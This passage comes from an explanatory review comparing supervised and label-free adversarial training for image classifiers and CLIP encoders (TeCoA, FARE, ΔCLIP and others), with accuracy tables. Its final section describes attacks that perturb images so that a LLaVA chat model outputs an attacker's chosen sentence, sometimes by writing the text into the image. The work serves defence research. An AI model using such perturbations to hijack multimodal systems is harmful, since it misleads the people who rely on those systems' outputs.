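If the guesses are right two-thirds of the time, the average of ỹ · y is 2/3 − 1/3, or one-third. The wrong guesses shrink the pattern without changing its direction, and the noise averages out as the number of examples grows. A linear classifier of this kind depends only on the direction, so even a mediocre first classifier can provide the labels for training a robust one.

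For real images, Carmon and colleagues used robust self-training. An ordinary classifier learns from the labelled images and guesses labels for the unlabelled ones, and a new network then trains adversarially on both sets. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For the adversarial step they used TRADES, which penalises changes in the predicted probabilities under attack. The table gives accuracy under the strongest attack they tried on each model, at a budget of 8/255.

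| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training, with the same additional images | 96.4% | 0% |

The additional images raised accuracy under attack by about seven points and also raised clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, they gave no protection.

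A second experiment by Carmon's group measured how much true labels mattered. It used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, with about 73,000 main training images and 531,000 easier ones. Training on the main set alone gave 75.3% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Adding the easier images raised accuracy to 86.0% with guessed labels and 86.4% with true labels. Guessed labels therefore gave 10.7 of the 11.1 points gained with true labels.

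Uesato and colleagues found nearly the same result on CIFAR-10. They kept the labels of only 4,000 images and used up to 32,000 others without labels. Accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 32.5% with the labelled images alone, 54.1% with the unlabelled images added, and 55.5% when the added images had their true labels. The unlabelled images therefore gave about 94% of the gain from labelled ones, slightly less than the "over 95%" stated in the paper. The attack was a 20-step version of FGSM, which they describe as significantly weaker than PGD with restarts.

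These methods depend on human labels more than the word "unlabelled" suggests. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, which was gathered with web searches and mostly shows things outside CIFAR-10's classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels to pick 50,000 suitable images per class, so the labels determined which images the network saw as well as what it learned about them. They also report that 8,000 labels, together with the 500,000 selected images, were enough to beat a network trained on all 50,000 labels. But the classifier that picked the images had presumably used all the labels, so the method probably needed more than 8,000. In the SVHN experiment and in Uesato's experiment with 4,000 labels, the unlabelled images came from the dataset itself, so people had already selected them.

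### Attacking the contrastive loss

Without any labels, even guessed ones, an attacker has no class to push an image out of. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, replaced the class with the identity of the individual image. Their method, RoCL, starts as SimCLR does, with two altered copies t(x) and t′(x) of one photograph. PGD then changes the first copy so that the network can no longer match it with the second:

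min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_con( t(x) + δ, t′(x), negatives ) ]

L_con is the contrastive loss. The perturbation might give one crop of a dog photograph features like those of a truck photograph. RoCL adds the attacked copy to the positives, so training pulls the features of all three versions of the dog photograph together. A second term in the loss trains the attacked copy to match t′(x) rather than the negatives.

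*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced ACL, which also trains an encoder to keep its features consistent under attack. ACL is meant to be used before fine-tuning on a labelled task.

Gupta's group ran both methods on CIFAR-10 and tried removing suspected false negatives, the change that had made ordinary SimCLR more robust. The next table shows these results alongside those of two supervised networks from the comparison by Carmon and colleagues. A dash means neither paper gives a value.

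| Adversarial training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 86.2% | 41.2% | 39.8% |
| ACL, suspected false negatives removed | 87.9% | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| RoCL | 86.0% | 43.6% | 40.8% |
| RoCL, suspected false negatives removed | 87.9% | 45.9% | 43.1% |
| Supervised, Mądry's version | 87.3% | 45.8% | – |
| Supervised, TRADES | 84.9% | 55.4% | – |

Under PGD, RoCL came within about two points of Mądry's supervised network, and matched it with false negatives removed. TRADES was still about ten points ahead. But undefended networks, supervised or not, scored 0% at this budget in Gupta and colleagues' tests, so most of the robustness that adversarial training can give doesn't require labels.

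The comparison is rough because the PGD settings differ, and the network sizes probably do too. Kim and colleagues report that RoCL's robust accuracy was comparable to that of TRADES in their own experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If they used the same network for both methods, part of the ten-point gap in the table comes from network size or training details rather than labels.

False negatives account for some of the remaining gap, since removing them added 2.3 points to RoCL under AutoAttack and 1.5 to ACL. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023), a short review, describes two other explanations. One line of work found that ACL's robustness depends on fine-tuning and improves with pseudo-labels and high-frequency information. Another traced a weakness to the positive pairs. An attacked copy resembles a different image, so training the model to represent it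 and the clean copy alike can presumably blur the clean copy's identity too. The proposed fix treats the two copies asymmetrically.

Pseudo-labels help here for the same reason that they help in robust self-training. They allow the training attacks to push images across class boundaries, which is the kind of attack the final classifier needs protection against. An attack that makes one dog photograph look like another doesn't serve this purpose, because confusing two dogs causes no classification error.

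Label-free adversarial training may therefore be more useful before supervised adversarial training than in place of it. According to Gupta and colleagues, Chen and others (2020) built robust versions of older self-supervised tasks and found that pretraining on them before robust fine-tuning gave significantly better robustness than adversarial training alone. Kim's group likewise obtained higher robust accuracy when it fine-tuned RoCL encoders with a supervised adversarial loss. Both methods used labels for fine-tuning, so these results don't show that label-free pretraining is enough on its own.

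### Fine-tuning CLIP with and without class labels

CLIP allows a closer test because two methods adversarially train the same encoder on the same ImageNet photographs, but only one uses the labels.

TeCoA, the supervised method, compares each attacked image z with the text descriptions of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With s_k(z) as the score of class k, it minimises

max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of −log [ exp(s_y(z)) / Σₖ exp(s_k(z)) ]

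FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues proposed, ignores both the labels and the text. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and minimises

max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖²

The new encoder φ thus learns to give an attacked image the features that the original encoder gave the clean one. Because z can also be the unchanged image, a small loss guarantees that clean images keep features close to the original ones. Anything built on the original features, such as a set of class descriptions or a chat model, should therefore keep working.

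Schlarmann's group trained a ViT-L/14 encoder with each method for two passes through ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of either 2/255 or 4/255. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They then ran the first two parts of AutoAttack. The last three columns average the results on 13 other datasets that were not used in fine-tuning.

| Method and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
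|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training with labels (TeCoA) gave 8 to 21 points more robust accuracy than training without them (FARE) at every attack budget. On the other datasets, FARE kept about seven points more clean accuracy, and the two methods mostly had similar robust accuracy. The clear exception was when models were trained at 2/255 and tested at 4/255, where TeCoA's robust accuracy was 6.5 points higher.

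FARE's half-point lead in the bottom row comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. Both models had 50.0% clean accuracy on PCAM, no better than guessing. Under attack, FARE scored 50.2% and TeCoA 44.0%. A model that gives every image the same answer would look perfectly robust on this test. Without PCAM, the two methods average 31.0% and 30.9%.

Labels still helped outside ImageNet when robustness is measured by relative drop, the share of correct answers a model loses under attack. TeCoA starts from lower clean accuracy than FARE on the other datasets, but it loses a smaller share of its correct answers. For models trained and tested at 4/255, the relative drop calculated from these averages is 41% for TeCoA and 47% for FARE. At 2/255, it is 27% for TeCoA and 36% for FARE.

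The experiment also changes more than the labels. TeCoA pulls every image towards one of 1,000 fixed texts, and its training doesn't reward preserving distinctions that ImageNet's labels leave out, such as those between car models. On Stanford Cars, which tests those distinctions, clean accuracy fell from 77.9% to 37.9% after TeCoA training at 4/255, compared with 63.8% for FARE. A better-controlled test would train TeCoA once with the true labels and once with CLIP's zero-shot predictions, which are correct for about three-quarters of ImageNet. If Carmon's results carry over, the difference would be small.

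Later work suggests that the narrow text causes some of the damage. Attacks on one simple description often fail against more detailed ones, so Zhang and colleagues developed SAFT, which attacks images against the average of several detailed descriptions during fine-tuning. On average over 15 datasets not used in training, they report at least 3.85% higher robust accuracy than earlier methods and the second-highest clean accuracy. SAFT still uses class labels to choose the descriptions, so using labels doesn't necessarily ruin an encoder for other tasks.

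FARE's preservation of the original features was a clearer advantage in a chat model. Schlarmann and colleagues put the encoders into LLaVA 1.5 without retraining the rest of the model. On a standard score for image captions, the original encoder reached 115.5, compared with 102.4 for FARE and 88.3 for TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Under attack at that budget, the original encoder scored 3.1, FARE 40.9 and TeCoA 35.3.

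### Adversarial training from the start

TeCoA and FARE repair a finished model with a small dataset. Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained an image-caption model adversarially from the beginning, on DataComp-1B, a web collection of more than a billion image-caption pairs. The attack changes each image so that it matches the wrong captions, and the model, ΔCLIP, learns to find the right one anyway:

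min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_con( x + δ, captions )

The text encoder was trained first on clean data and then kept fixed to save computation. Training of the image encoder began with small images and only two PGD steps per image, then moved to larger images, more steps and a budget of 8/255 at the end. The image encoder processed about 5.8 billion samples in total, more than 2,000 times as many as TeCoA or FARE used for adversarial fine-tuning. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

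The next table shows accuracy with and without an attack at 4/255 for TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at the same budget. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published results on nine other datasets. The TeCoA and FARE values differ slightly from those above because the attacks used a different random sample of images.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Nine others, clean | Nine others, attacked |
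|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 23.3% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 73.0% | 56.3% |

ΔCLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, but it beat the method that did by more than 17 points on ImageNet. At this scale, a model can evidently become robust without class labels.

Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet, whose images are much less varied than the web's. The Stanford Cars results fit this explanation: under attack, ΔCLIP kept 88.0% accuracy and FARE kept 12.7%. But ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder (ViT-H/14 instead of ViT-L/14), takes larger images, was trained at a higher final budget, and learned from computer-written captions as well as the original ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from starting adversarial training early.

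It is also unclear how much adversarial training reduced ΔCLIP's clean accuracy. ΔCLIP roughly matches the clean accuracy of OpenAI's model, but that model is smaller and was trained on fewer images. The comparison lacks the right baseline, an ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on the same data. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, ΔCLIP's clean accuracy was only 37.8%, compared with about 62% for three ordinary CLIP models. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 5.0%, below that of TeCoA and FARE.

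The same group added a second stage of adversarial training, attacking images while training a chat model built on ΔCLIP. This helped most against larger perturbations. On questions about pictures, it raised accuracy under perturbations of 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.8% to 69.5%. When they tried the second stage with an ordinary CLIP encoder, training collapsed.

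### Does more data change the gap?

Robust training keeps improving with more images, but the gains shrink. Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 pseudo-labelled images gave roughly half the benefit of 500,000. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.83 points.

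One reason is that both studies took the images that a classifier rated most likely to belong to a CIFAR-10 class, so each enlargement added images that were less relevant. In the simple mathematical model, if only half the unlabelled examples are relevant, training needs twice as many relevant ones, or four times as many examples in total. Irrelevant images hurt real networks less, and Carmon's group still saw noticeable gains when half the images were random.

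This favours a model like CLIP, which has to handle almost any subject, so far more web images are relevant to it than to a classifier with ten classes. This might explain why ΔCLIP could benefit from billions of samples, although the study didn't vary the amount of data.

In tests by Liu's group, adversarially trained image classifiers also benefited from being larger. But none of these experiments compared adversarially trained label-free and supervised models at several matched sizes, so they can't show whether the gap between the two narrows.

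### How far the attacks tested these defences

Many defences looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. Adversarial training is less prone to this than methods that clean or distort the input, because it adds no component for the attacker to get around. A white-box attack on the trained network is therefore already an attack on the defence.

Measuring the robustness of an adversarially trained network still requires a strong attack. Carmon and colleagues tuned PGD specifically against their own network, which lowered its accuracy only from 63.1% to 62.5%. Accuracy fell further for a network adversarially trained on labelled ImageNet images and then adapted to CIFAR-10, from 57.4% under the usual attacks to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set when the attack restarted 1,000 times.

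The tests of TeCoA, FARE and ΔCLIP did not include Square Attack, which can reveal when a network's gradients are misleading. Zhang's group tested SAFT with several attacks and with descriptions not used in training, which is a sensible check for a defence built around particular wording.

One test of chat models counted an attack on LLaVA as successful only if the model produced the attacker's exact sentence. The attack always succeeded with the original encoder, but never succeeded at 4/255 with TeCoA or FARE encoders trained at that budget. However, Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that a model that describes the wrong picture also passes this test. When they raised the budget to 16/255, the attack succeeded in 65.0% of cases with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with their most heavily trained model. TeCoA's rate may be lower than FARE's partly because TeCoA tends to give answers unrelated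 to the picture.

At that budget, some perturbations against the adversarially trained chat models also stopped looking like noise and contained recognisable parts of the sentence the attacker wanted, written into the image. These perturbations again exploited the typographic weakness, which training against small pixel changes had not removed. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest adding images with misleading text to the training data, but have not yet tried it.
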